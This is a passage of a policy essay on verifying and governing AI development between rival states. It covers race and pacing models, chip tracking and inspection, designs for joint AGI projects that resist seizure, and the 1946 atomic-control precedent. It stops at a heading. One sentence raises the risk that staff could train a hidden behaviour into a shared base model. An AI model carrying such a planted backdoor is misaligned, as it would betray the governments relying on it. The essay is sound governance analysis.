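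Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous where the banned activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work, or on a site that holds other secrets. In these respects, AI looks more like aircraft than battleships. One data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency, and an inspector who learned how to verify its work might also learn how to sabotage it. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be more dangerous for closed societies, which would make them harder for Beijing to accept than for Washington.

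An outside body could inspect both sides and report only whether each had complied. That would solve the problem if both sides trusted the inspectors to be impartial and to keep rival spies out, but the Iraqi case shows why they might not.

Shared staff and computing would make it easier to check for a secret project. American and Chinese researchers who worked together every day would know what their own lab was doing without inspectors. They would also know what frontier research requires, and they might notice if several talented colleagues left for jobs that nobody could describe. If the lab also owned most of the advanced chips, inspectors would have fewer other places to search.

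But a secret project would be somewhere else, perhaps at a military site its government would least want inspected. Staff could also take the lab's methods home and shorten their own country's breakout time. Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, each country would have roughly half the computing power for running models, so someone would have to check that neither was using its half to train new ones.

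### Why faster detection can make stopping harder

Even if neither cheats, two rivals may be unable to stop if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that develop a dangerous technology at a fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Each advance at the frontier may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but the danger is over once both have stopped.

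If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is a point after which a firm would rather stop if its rival has. The extra profit from continuing is no longer worth the risk. Each firm can then stop knowing that the other will follow, so both stop by that point.

If news that one firm has stopped takes time to reach its rival, the first firm to stop falls behind, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If the delay is too long, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both stop still exist. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the delay can average up to 15 periods before this happens, even though a continuing race would end in disaster after only one period on average. Firms tolerate such a long delay because a race that dangerous is worth very little to them.

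The results get much worse when the firms don't trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. The outcome then depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational, meaning willing to stop under the right conditions. The figures below apply their formulas to the same example, with an average delay of two periods.

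| Trust: the chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% (low) | Both firms always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% (medium) | Rational firms may stop immediately, or both may race until disaster |
| Above 17% (high) | Rational firms can still stop immediately, and the risk that they race forever falls as trust rises |

At 50% trust, for example, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

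Faster detection doesn't help at every level of trust. Suppose both firms plan to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to continue a little longer, until it sees that the other has stopped. When detection is slow, waiting is a bad idea because the firm risks disaster in the meantime. When detection is faster, waiting adds little risk, so both firms wait and neither stops. A firm becomes willing to stop first only when detection is faster still, because its rival will soon see and follow.

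With about 8% trust, the firms can agree to stop together if the average delay is longer than 2.3 periods or shorter than about 0.6. Between those values, they always race.

I wouldn't give this perverse effect much weight in designing a treaty. By my calculation, it occurs in the model's example only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. It also depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A firm that stopped and then found its rival still racing would surely want to resume, which makes waiting less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh leave that case to later work, but note that the threat to resume could support either earlier stopping or a longer race.

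The low levels of trust in the table are also misleading, because they assume a technology so dangerous that stopping is worthwhile even if the rival probably won't follow. If the hazard is 0.6 a period instead of 1, the firms always race unless trust is above 38%. Rivals need much less trust to stop if they agree that the technology is very dangerous than if they think it is only somewhat dangerous.

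### Pacing, and models that nobody has seen

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), motivated by Amodei's call to pace the frontier, models two firms that can slow down AI development and speed up again. Safety research can handle AI up to a certain level of capability, which rises at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop AI. Disaster is possible only if at least one firm is above that level, and the risk may grow the further above it a firm goes.

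The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. Let *α* measure how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race as an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
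| Between that and (1 − *g*)*α* | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 is between these limits, so both outcomes are stable. Two firms that start level each get 0.40 from pacing and 0.34 from racing, measured against their current profits. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm with a small lead gets slightly less from slowing down than from racing, so it doesn't slow down. This is the trust dilemma again, except that faster safety research helps to resolve it. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out a permanent race.

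In the setup so far, each firm can see how capable the other's AI is. In reality, companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can use this delay to race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheating firm has a lasting lead.

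In the middle range, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is short enough. The table gives the longest tolerable delay for the same example, assuming the hazard is constant once capability exceeds the safe level. In one unit of time, a firm racing against a stationary rival would multiply its profits about sevenfold.

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
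| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

The answer therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the firms think a race would be. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the AI-testing nonprofit METR, follow their internal work. An evaluator inside a neutral project could do the same for the project's members, but it wouldn't see a project that a member denied having.

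### What changes for states

Both papers mention in footnotes that their results might apply to the United States and China. A government should care about more than the profits lost in a disaster, which favours restraint. The effect of fiercer competition is less clear. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms whose profits depend more on being ahead may push the technology further before they stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a shared race is less profitable when a rival's progress does more damage to profits. Pacing can then survive at a lower hazard, at least when the hazard is constant above the safe level.

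But both models assume that the loser stays in business, however far behind it falls, so a firm caught racing in secret has to face the race that follows. A state that has gained a decisive advantage by the time it is caught doesn't face that race, because it has already won. For states, the longest tolerable delay in detection therefore can't be more than the breakout time minus the response time, even where the table shows that firms could tolerate any delay. For example, if breakout takes six months and a response takes three, a rival that learns of the project four months after it starts can't respond in time.

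States can also punish a cheat with sanctions, sabotage or war, whereas the firms can only race. That should make cheating less attractive if the punishment comes in time. The "crazy" rival might be a government whose leaders are sure they can control a superintelligence and nobody else can be trusted with it. Such a government could be rational, and no amount of transparency would persuade it to stop.

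### What inspectors can check in 2026

Ideally, an agreement would ban dangerous AI directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this impossible for now because people understand the dangers too poorly. It focuses instead on checking that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

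Large data centres are the easiest part of a secret project to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a classifier by Joshua Clymer that used satellite images to find every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Cooling equipment makes sites of that size recognisable, but a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. These results come from a single open study of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

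Sales records and company documents can fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

New chips should be easier to track than existing ones. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. An agreement could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, though no international system does so yet. If the tracking worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

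A further check would confirm that chips stay where they are supposed to be. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, though it doesn't show what the chip is doing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive and says that existing technology could support it, but governments don't yet use it to enforce export controls. It would be sensible to try it for that purpose before relying on it in a treaty.

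Inspectors can visit sites to check for a secret project. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues, whose highest level of assurance combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. They judged that level not yet feasible.

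Instruments could do some of the monitoring between visits. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded its current during permitted work. A detector trained only on those recordings flagged almost all hidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in several ways. This sort of tool might satisfy both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements, like the sensor at the missile factory, because the inspector can measure current without reading anyone's data.

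The result still comes from one chip and a small model in a laboratory. Kimpson didn't test the detector against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise, and found that corrupt recordings of the permitted work could make the detector fail without warning. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is excellent for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings.

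Other tools have been proposed but not built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. If inspectors asked later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that the think tank IFP has urged the United States to speed up work on verification technology.

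If all these checks fail at a declared site, inspectors can still insist that its owner turn off the power. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as a last resort, and a shutdown is hard to fake. They don't discuss how the United States and China would confirm each other's enforcement, or what should happen after a violation.

Checks involving people are the least developed. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five would protect whistleblowers and only two would track where AI researchers work. A whistleblower could reveal a site that no satellite would find, but a government that runs a secret project will choose staff it expects to keep quiet.

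Governments test the abilities of AI models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But they can test only the models they can get, so a member that handed over its second-best model and hid its best would pass.

### What would escape

How much a hidden site matters depends on how much computing a dangerous model takes to train. Proposed agreements differ on this by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, while two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the limit at 10^27. The table shows how long hidden sites would take to reach each limit, assuming an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

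| H100s at the hidden site | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | About 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | About 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

If only training runs above 10^27 operations are dangerous, a government that cheats needs about 100,000 chips, and other governments have a reasonable chance of finding them. If 10^24 is enough, it could finish a run in a month at a site that looks like a hotel from above. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for any given ability, so governments that agree on the higher limit may have to lower it later. Developers are also learning to spread training across distant sites, which would let a cheating government split a large project into small ones.

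Theft is even harder to catch, because a thief doesn't have to train a model from scratch. In a joint lab that shares its results, each member would already have the weights. Improving an existing model can take much less computing than building one, and MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for such improvements. A hundred chips in a container could reach that limit in a month.

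A state would still need a great many chips to run enough copies of the improved model to dominate anyone. It would struggle to hide them, but wouldn't need to if it could switch its declared data centres to the new model at the last moment. Inspectors might notice within hours, and it would then matter how quickly their governments could act. When breakout takes six months, cutting the response time from three months to one lowers the chance of a successful breakout from 55% to 37%. For the same reduction, inspectors would have to raise their monthly detection rate from 0.2 to 0.33.

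## Designing a project that no state can seize

Finding a rival's secret project is of little use if the rival can take over the shared one. A neutral project would gather scarce researchers, vast numbers of chips and the most capable models in a few buildings. Whoever controlled those buildings might gain the advantage that the project exists to deny everyone. *Capture* means a takeover of the project by a member or by the state that hosts the site.

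In the basic example, winning is worth 100, the project 60 and losing 0. Suppose the host has a one-in-five chance of seizing the project and winning outright. The project is then worth 68 to the host and 48 to its rival. A rival with a 35% chance of winning a race would still join, but one with an even chance wouldn't. So a state that is far behind might tolerate a project that somewhat favors the host, while a close competitor would insist on strong safeguards against seizure. The host gains from weak safeguards, so it has a reason to call strong ones impractical.

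### What a suspicious member would want

| Part of the design | What a member fears | A rule that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Its rival buys control | Fixed shares that nobody can buy up |
| Votes | Its rival and the rival's allies outvote it | No majority for either side's bloc |
| Vetoes | The project makes an irreversible decision against its interests | Each rival can block a short list of decisions |
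| Site | The host sends in soldiers | Equal facilities in each rival's territory, or several in third countries |
| Staff | The rival's people run the teams that matter | Mixed teams, and inspectors from both sides who can see everything |
| Custody of weights | The rival takes the only complete copy | Both rivals hold a full copy, or neither does |
| Shutdown | The rival keeps a captured site running, or cuts off a service in a crisis | Either can halt training, but neither can switch off the other's finished models |
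| Access to finished models | The rival gets a better version, or gets it sooner | The same model on the same day |
| Compute for running them | The rival runs many more copies | An agreed split, with each share on its owner's territory |

Rules about ownership and votes work only while governments obey them, and a state could ignore them if its soldiers occupied the data centre. A good test of any design is therefore what each rival would have immediately after the project collapsed. If both would have the same models and similar numbers of chips, neither would gain much by wrecking the project.

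A project can pass this test for its weights by giving each rival a full copy or by ensuring that neither has one. Full copies reduce the gain from seizing the site, but they give a dangerous model more places to leak from. If nobody has a full copy, leaks are less likely, but a government that assembled one would have something its rival lacked.

### A copy for each side

Goldstein and Salib choose full copies. They imagine merging, say, OpenAI and DeepSeek into a lab called "OpenSeek". The American and Chinese governments would put their AI investment into it, and it would offer the highest pay and the most chips so that it stayed the best lab in the world. Its staff would train one base model, then adapt it into American and Chinese versions suited to each country's politics and values.

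Sharing the latest weights and splitting the compute for running the models equally deals well with the fears about access. If China already had the weights and half the chips, an American government that seized the lab would get its equipment and some of its staff, but no finished model that China lacked. Its gain would be a head start on the next model.

The size of the host's head start would depend on matters the proposal leaves open, which include voting, location, shutdown and who keeps the weights during training. If the training cluster were in Nevada, American officials would control each new model until the lab delivered it. Twin clusters in the United States and China could exchange copies of the partly trained model every day, which would cut either country's head start to about a day but make training slower. Each side would also need to inspect the base model's training, because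 the other side's staff might otherwise train in a hidden behaviour that survived in both countries' versions.

Voting is awkward with only two members, because equal votes give each a veto and unequal votes give one of them control. Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Executive Council would begin with the United States and China, and either could block a change. That suits a treaty meant to stop AI development, but a lab that has to stay ahead of every competitor can't run if either member can block its decisions.

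The two governments could start a joint project before they fully trusted each other. Sastry and colleagues suggest that rivals could raise their investments step by step, each responding to the other. As the investments grew, neither would have enough left over to hide a project of similar size, and either could withhold its next contribution if it became worried.

### One site and no copies

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a much more secretive project, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations everywhere else and withhold AI chips from countries that refused to sign the agreement or broke its rules.

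The facility would be in a neutral place such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Its sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their lives outside work, and face prison if they revealed secrets. They couldn't move to similar AI projects after leaving. Any country could join, but few people would see the most advanced research, and the consortium would vet its findings before sharing them even with researchers from member states. Members would receive the products, beginning with medical and scientific discoveries.

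Singapore is less likely than a superpower to use the project to dominate anyone. But a small host would struggle to stop a superpower from seizing the building, and a seizure would immediately give one government everything the project had built. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten labs as an alternative, which would spread that risk but make secrets harder to keep.

The proposal also lacks a voting rule, which is a serious gap when so much of the work is secret. Somebody has to appoint the director, decide which scientists get clearance and declare a model safe, and governments that couldn't see the research would have to trust that person's judgment.

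### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the rules in far more detail, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

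Votes would depend on equity. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block these alone. Any four of the nine founders could also block them, because only five would remain and the rule requires six. If the eight smaller founders had equal stakes, four of them could block a major decision with 7.5% of the votes.

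However, this protection is weaker than it looks. Companies that buy equity get no votes, so the more equity they buy, the larger the US share of the remaining votes.

| Who holds the 23% for sale | American share of votes | Extra votes needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 52% | 14.7 points |
| Countries and companies hold half each | 58.8% | 7.9 points |
| Companies hold all of it, or nobody has bought any yet | 67.5% | None |

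If unsold shares carry no votes, the last row describes the project's first day. The United States would then need support from only five other founders. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is the probability that a founder completes a winning group when the founders declare their support in a random order. With this requirement, the United States would complete the group whenever it came sixth, seventh, eighth or ninth, so it would have four ninths of the power, or 44%. Each of the others would have about 7%.

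But the draft treaty omits the founders' rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. The United States, with 67.5% of the votes, could therefore make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight, since the main text of the plan includes the rule, but a Japanese or German negotiator would want it fixed.

MacAskill presumes that Washington would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could still join and buy equity. Even if China bought the whole 23% and every country in good standing voted with it, together they would have 33%, just short of the third needed to block a major decision. China would host none of the project's compute and hold no part of the weights. As a member, it would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations. If it stayed out and trained such models, it would lose all AI-related trade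 with the members.

Beijing would almost certainly regard this as a rival's project. The main reason Forethought gives for Washington to like it is that the United States could "entrench its dominance in AI". In the earlier illustration of a power shift, the trailing state preferred war to letting its strength fall below 43%. Under this project, China would get cheap access to restricted models, a share of the profits and a promise to respect its sovereignty.

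The plan, though, is meant to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship once it has AGI. Allies with a veto might do that quite well, but they can't reassure Beijing.

### A company that anyone can invest in

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on company law instead of a new international organisation. One or more AI companies, probably American, would sell shares to investors around the world, including rival governments. Chinese shareholders would receive profits and votes, so China would have somewhat less reason to race against the company or sabotage it.

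Bostrom suggests that no country should own more than perhaps 20% of the shares, and gives an example with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. With classes like these, a limit on shares would do little without a limit on votes. If one share in a hundred carried 1,000 votes and all the others carried one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

The main argument for the model is that American law protects property better than it protects treaties. A later act of Congress can override a treaty, but the Constitution entitles even foreign shareholders to compensation if the government takes their property. Bostrom acknowledges that the US government can freeze foreign assets in an emergency, but would place data centres and model weights abroad for further protection.

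But compensation is a poor substitute for AGI, as one of Bostrom's own examples shows. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux Nation in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty, and in 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land. Even if a Chinese fund won a similar case over its shares, China would still have gone without the technology.

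Washington could also exclude China without seizing China's shares, by forbidding the company to sell its best AI models abroad. Bostrom expects that China might run its own programme for this reason, even if it trusted the United States to respect its property. He claims only that the governance model would make the race somewhat less urgent than a purely American project would.

### Could the host be stopped?

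A host state has ended a joint project with an ally before. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would cooperate on atomic energy and continue to do so after the war unless both decided otherwise. In 1946, after the bomb had worked, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped develop. Britain then had to recreate the technology at great expense.

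A project can reduce the danger of seizure by spreading its sites among several countries, an idea that goes back to the atomic plans of 1946, and by letting members turn off a captured site. An off-switch that waits for a command is easy to defeat, because the host can cut the cable that carries it. Bostrom describes a better switch, which lets a data centre run only while it keeps receiving signed messages from enough countries. If nine countries send messages and the centre needs messages from four, any six countries could stop it by staying silent, and a host that cut the cable would stop it too.

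The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which combines MAIM with international control of most frontier compute, would make it easier to stop AI development. Roughly 30% of the members could shut down a site, and the sites would be far from cities so that a state could bomb them as a last resort. With only two members, either each can stop the centre alone or both must agree. Requiring both to agree gives no protection against a member that is also the host, because it could block the shutdown.

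All this depends on equipment that governments can't yet buy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists enforcement built into chips among the mechanisms that don't exist at the quality a treaty would need. A host with months of physical access might also replace the parts that check the messages.

Governments may not want chips with remote kill switches. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the compute researcher Lennart Heim's observation that even allies might avoid chips that someone else could turn off, and argues that several governments should have to authorise any such action. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a second version of the same plan, MacAskill accepts that Washington might refuse kill switches. Each founding country could instead own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its own. If the United States seized the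 project, its allies could then deny it their chips, but not the ones it already owned.

### Leaks, theft and dangerous knowledge

A state could steal the project's models and methods without seizing its buildings. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, could keep them from spies. Goldstein and Salib are much less worried about leaks between the American and Chinese researchers, which they call "a feature" because both countries are supposed to advance together.

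The two positions apply to different kinds of leak. If a Chinese engineer tells Beijing about a new training method, Beijing learns only what the joint lab would have shared anyway. A leak becomes a problem if Beijing uses the method in a secret project, or if a criminal group steals the weights.

Splitting the weights would make theft harder. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a way of dividing a key into pieces. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member knows one other point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and read off the key, but one member alone learns nothing about it. With a curve that takes six points to draw, and nine members holding one point each, any six members can recover the key.

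Suppose each government has an independent 5% chance of having its secrets stolen in a given year. If two governments hold full copies, the chance of at least one theft is about 10%, and if nine do, it is 37%. If nine governments each hold one piece and thieves need six, the chance that they steal enough pieces that year is about one in a million.

The real risk would be far higher, because someone has to unlock a model to run it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a related method called model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body issues the keys. This could delay a model's release, but the lab that trained it could still misuse it internally, and so could a host whose engineers ran the machines.

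Tight security can also make a project less neutral. MAGIC's compartments would hinder spies, but scientists who can't see each other's work can't assure their governments that nobody is misusing it. A joint lab whose staff mix freely is easier to monitor but also to steal from. Giving a few inspectors from each side full access while restricting everyone else might be a tolerable compromise.

Even without theft, sharing puts dangerous abilities in more hands. Once two governments have a model's weights, neither can recall the other's copy, and either could remove the safeguards or publish the weights. Safety research can also be risky to share. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that lets a small model do the work of a larger one. If it became public, others could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable.

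The project could keep the weights and let members use its models over a network, so it could refuse requests for help with, say, a biological weapon. Under MacAskill's plan, countries in good standing would get this kind of access. But this access could stop in a crisis, so a government that expected a confrontation over Taiwan would want its own copy of the weights.

The danger added by sharing a model depends on who receives it. China is perhaps four to nine months behind the United States, so a joint lab would give China access roughly that much sooner. Giving the weights to a hundred countries would give most of them access years sooner, and some might never have built such a model themselves. The objection is therefore much stronger against wide distribution than against a lab with two members.

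### A power of its own

A project strong enough to stop any state from dominating the others might be able to dominate them all. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how this could happen without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide what values and instructions its AGI followed. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems that could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and prevent anyone else from catching up. The board might give power back to governments, but that would be its own choice.

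The danger depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project needs outside suppliers. It may also grow as more countries join. Other countries could threaten a national project with war or refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment. They would have less leverage over a consortium that contained most of the strong countries and the entire chip supply chain. Adding members makes it harder for one state to capture the project, but leaves fewer outsiders able to resist the project itself.

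MAGIC would also have police powers. According to *Taking control* (2023), a later account of the proposal, one of its tasks would be to prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. Sastry and colleagues see advantages in a joint project but warn that it could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history.

Besides offering outsiders benefits and reassurances, Forethought proposes that governments share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It also says the founding agreement should fix each country's votes, because AGI might let a country multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote everyone else. The first rules should be temporary. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, they would be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

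The expiry date is the least convincing of these, because by then the project might be strong enough to ignore it. This is the familiar commitment problem, with the project as the rising power.

*AGI and World Government* would also give authoritarian countries little formal say. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. For anyone who expects the project to end up governing the world, this is a serious argument against giving China equal power. Chinese leaders would see it as an argument against neutrality, which it also is.

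The joint lab avoids part of the problem by handing its models to the two governments as it finishes them. The governments would own most of the compute for running the models, so the lab would have little power of its own. Every other country would then face two superpowers with superintelligence instead of one. That may be safer for those countries, since each superpower could restrain the other, but the two could also agree to divide the world between them.

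### Would vetoes paralyse it?

A project can do less when more governments have to agree. Suppose each member independently supports nine out of ten sensible proposals. If every member has a veto, two members would approve 81% of the proposals and nine members would approve 39%. If only six of the nine had to agree, they would approve 99%. The introduction to the *Forethought series* presents American control of daily business as a way to avoid bureaucracy. Rivals couldn't accept American control, but they could appoint a director for a fixed term and limit their vetoes to a short list of decisions.

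The governments in a joint project could also make training easier to stop than to start. For an American government project, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes letting either the technical staff or the leaders call an emergency pause, and requiring evidence of safety before each new stage. A joint lab might require both governments to approve a large training run but allow either one to halt it.

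A government could abuse the right to halt, for instance to give its own secret project time to catch up. To limit this, pauses could lapse after a month unless the other government or an agreed panel of scientists extended them. But then a government that sincerely believed a model was dangerous could delay it only briefly on its own, and neither superpower is likely to grant a panel enough independence to overrule it.

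Deadlock would do less harm to MAGIC than to the joint lab. If nobody else may develop advanced AI, a project that can't agree on its next step loses time and delays some medicines. The joint lab works only while it is the best in the world. If it stopped making progress for long, private companies would overtake it, and each government would have a reason to take its copy of the weights and continue the work alone.

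## What happened when rivals were offered neutral control

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed handing the technology over to an international body. The Soviet Union refused. This is the closest precedent for a neutral AI project, because the leader offered to give up its lead before its rival could match it. Rivals have been more successful at keeping each other out of territory that each feared the other would take. In the 1960s the United States also built a successful international satellite network, but without the Soviet Union.

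### An owner for the dangerous work

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, to work out how to control atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes their plan, now known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

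The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection, but concluded that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for power stations involves much of the same work as making bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at a country's intentions. Watching a single uranium separation plant would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors who did no research themselves might not recognise a new kind of factory, and few good scientists would want such a dreary job. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

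They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own and run all the dangerous work. It would mine uranium and thorium, enrich uranium, make plutonium and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical research with radioactive tracers. They could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would take two or three years to turn into weapons. (Denaturing fuel in this way isn't actually possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, but people believed it was at the time.)

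Ownership would make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine is a violation, so inspectors don't have to work out what the uranium is for. The consultants thought no country could hide a bomb programme, because it would involve so many violations, from the mine to the finished weapon. The Authority's scientists would also be leaders in the field, so they would know what to look for.

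The consultants didn't think the Authority could stop a country from seizing the plants on its soil, and they expected any UN guard to be little more than a token. The Authority would instead spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. A country that seized the plants on its own soil would then gain little, because other countries would have similar plants on theirs.

This protection had a drawback, because spreading the plants would shorten the breakout time of every country that hosted one. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, said in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. If it seized a working plant, it might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. But the seizure of a uranium plant would be obvious, so the other countries would be warned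 and could use the time to arm themselves. A joint AI lab would shorten breakout time too, but a government that secretly misused its copy of a model might give no warning.

### Who would give up what first

The United States would hand over control in stages. The consultants wanted the Authority to take control of raw materials first and production plants later. It could leave research on explosives until last. American scientists would share their knowledge in matching stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb.

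The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. To reassure Americans, the consultants wrote that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the arrangement collapsed partway through, but this can't have reassured the Soviet government.

Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto penalties, even against itself. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for countries that broke the atomic agreement, with no veto to protect them. He also made it more explicit that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a control system, including penalties, was in operation.

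According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the plan also called for a survey of Soviet resources first. The United States could then have learned some of the Soviet Union's secrets and withdrawn before giving up many of its own, which they call a "hidden U.S. veto". The confident leader in the earlier bargaining examples asks for more than half of the project, whereas the American plan promised eventual equality but gave the United States an advantage at every stage before that.

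Much of the debate that followed was about the Security Council veto, although abolishing it would probably have changed little. Critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if the agreement broke down, so would cooperation at the United Nations. The other great powers would then have to decide whether to go to war, with or without a vote. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the clause "unrealistic".

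The Soviet Union had good reason to care about its veto, because the other members of the Security Council usually outvoted it. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission* describes the veto as a great comfort to Soviet leaders and the closed Soviet border as one of their most important defences. Baruch was asking them to give up both in exchange for penalties that other countries might not dare to impose on a superpower.

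### The Soviet reply

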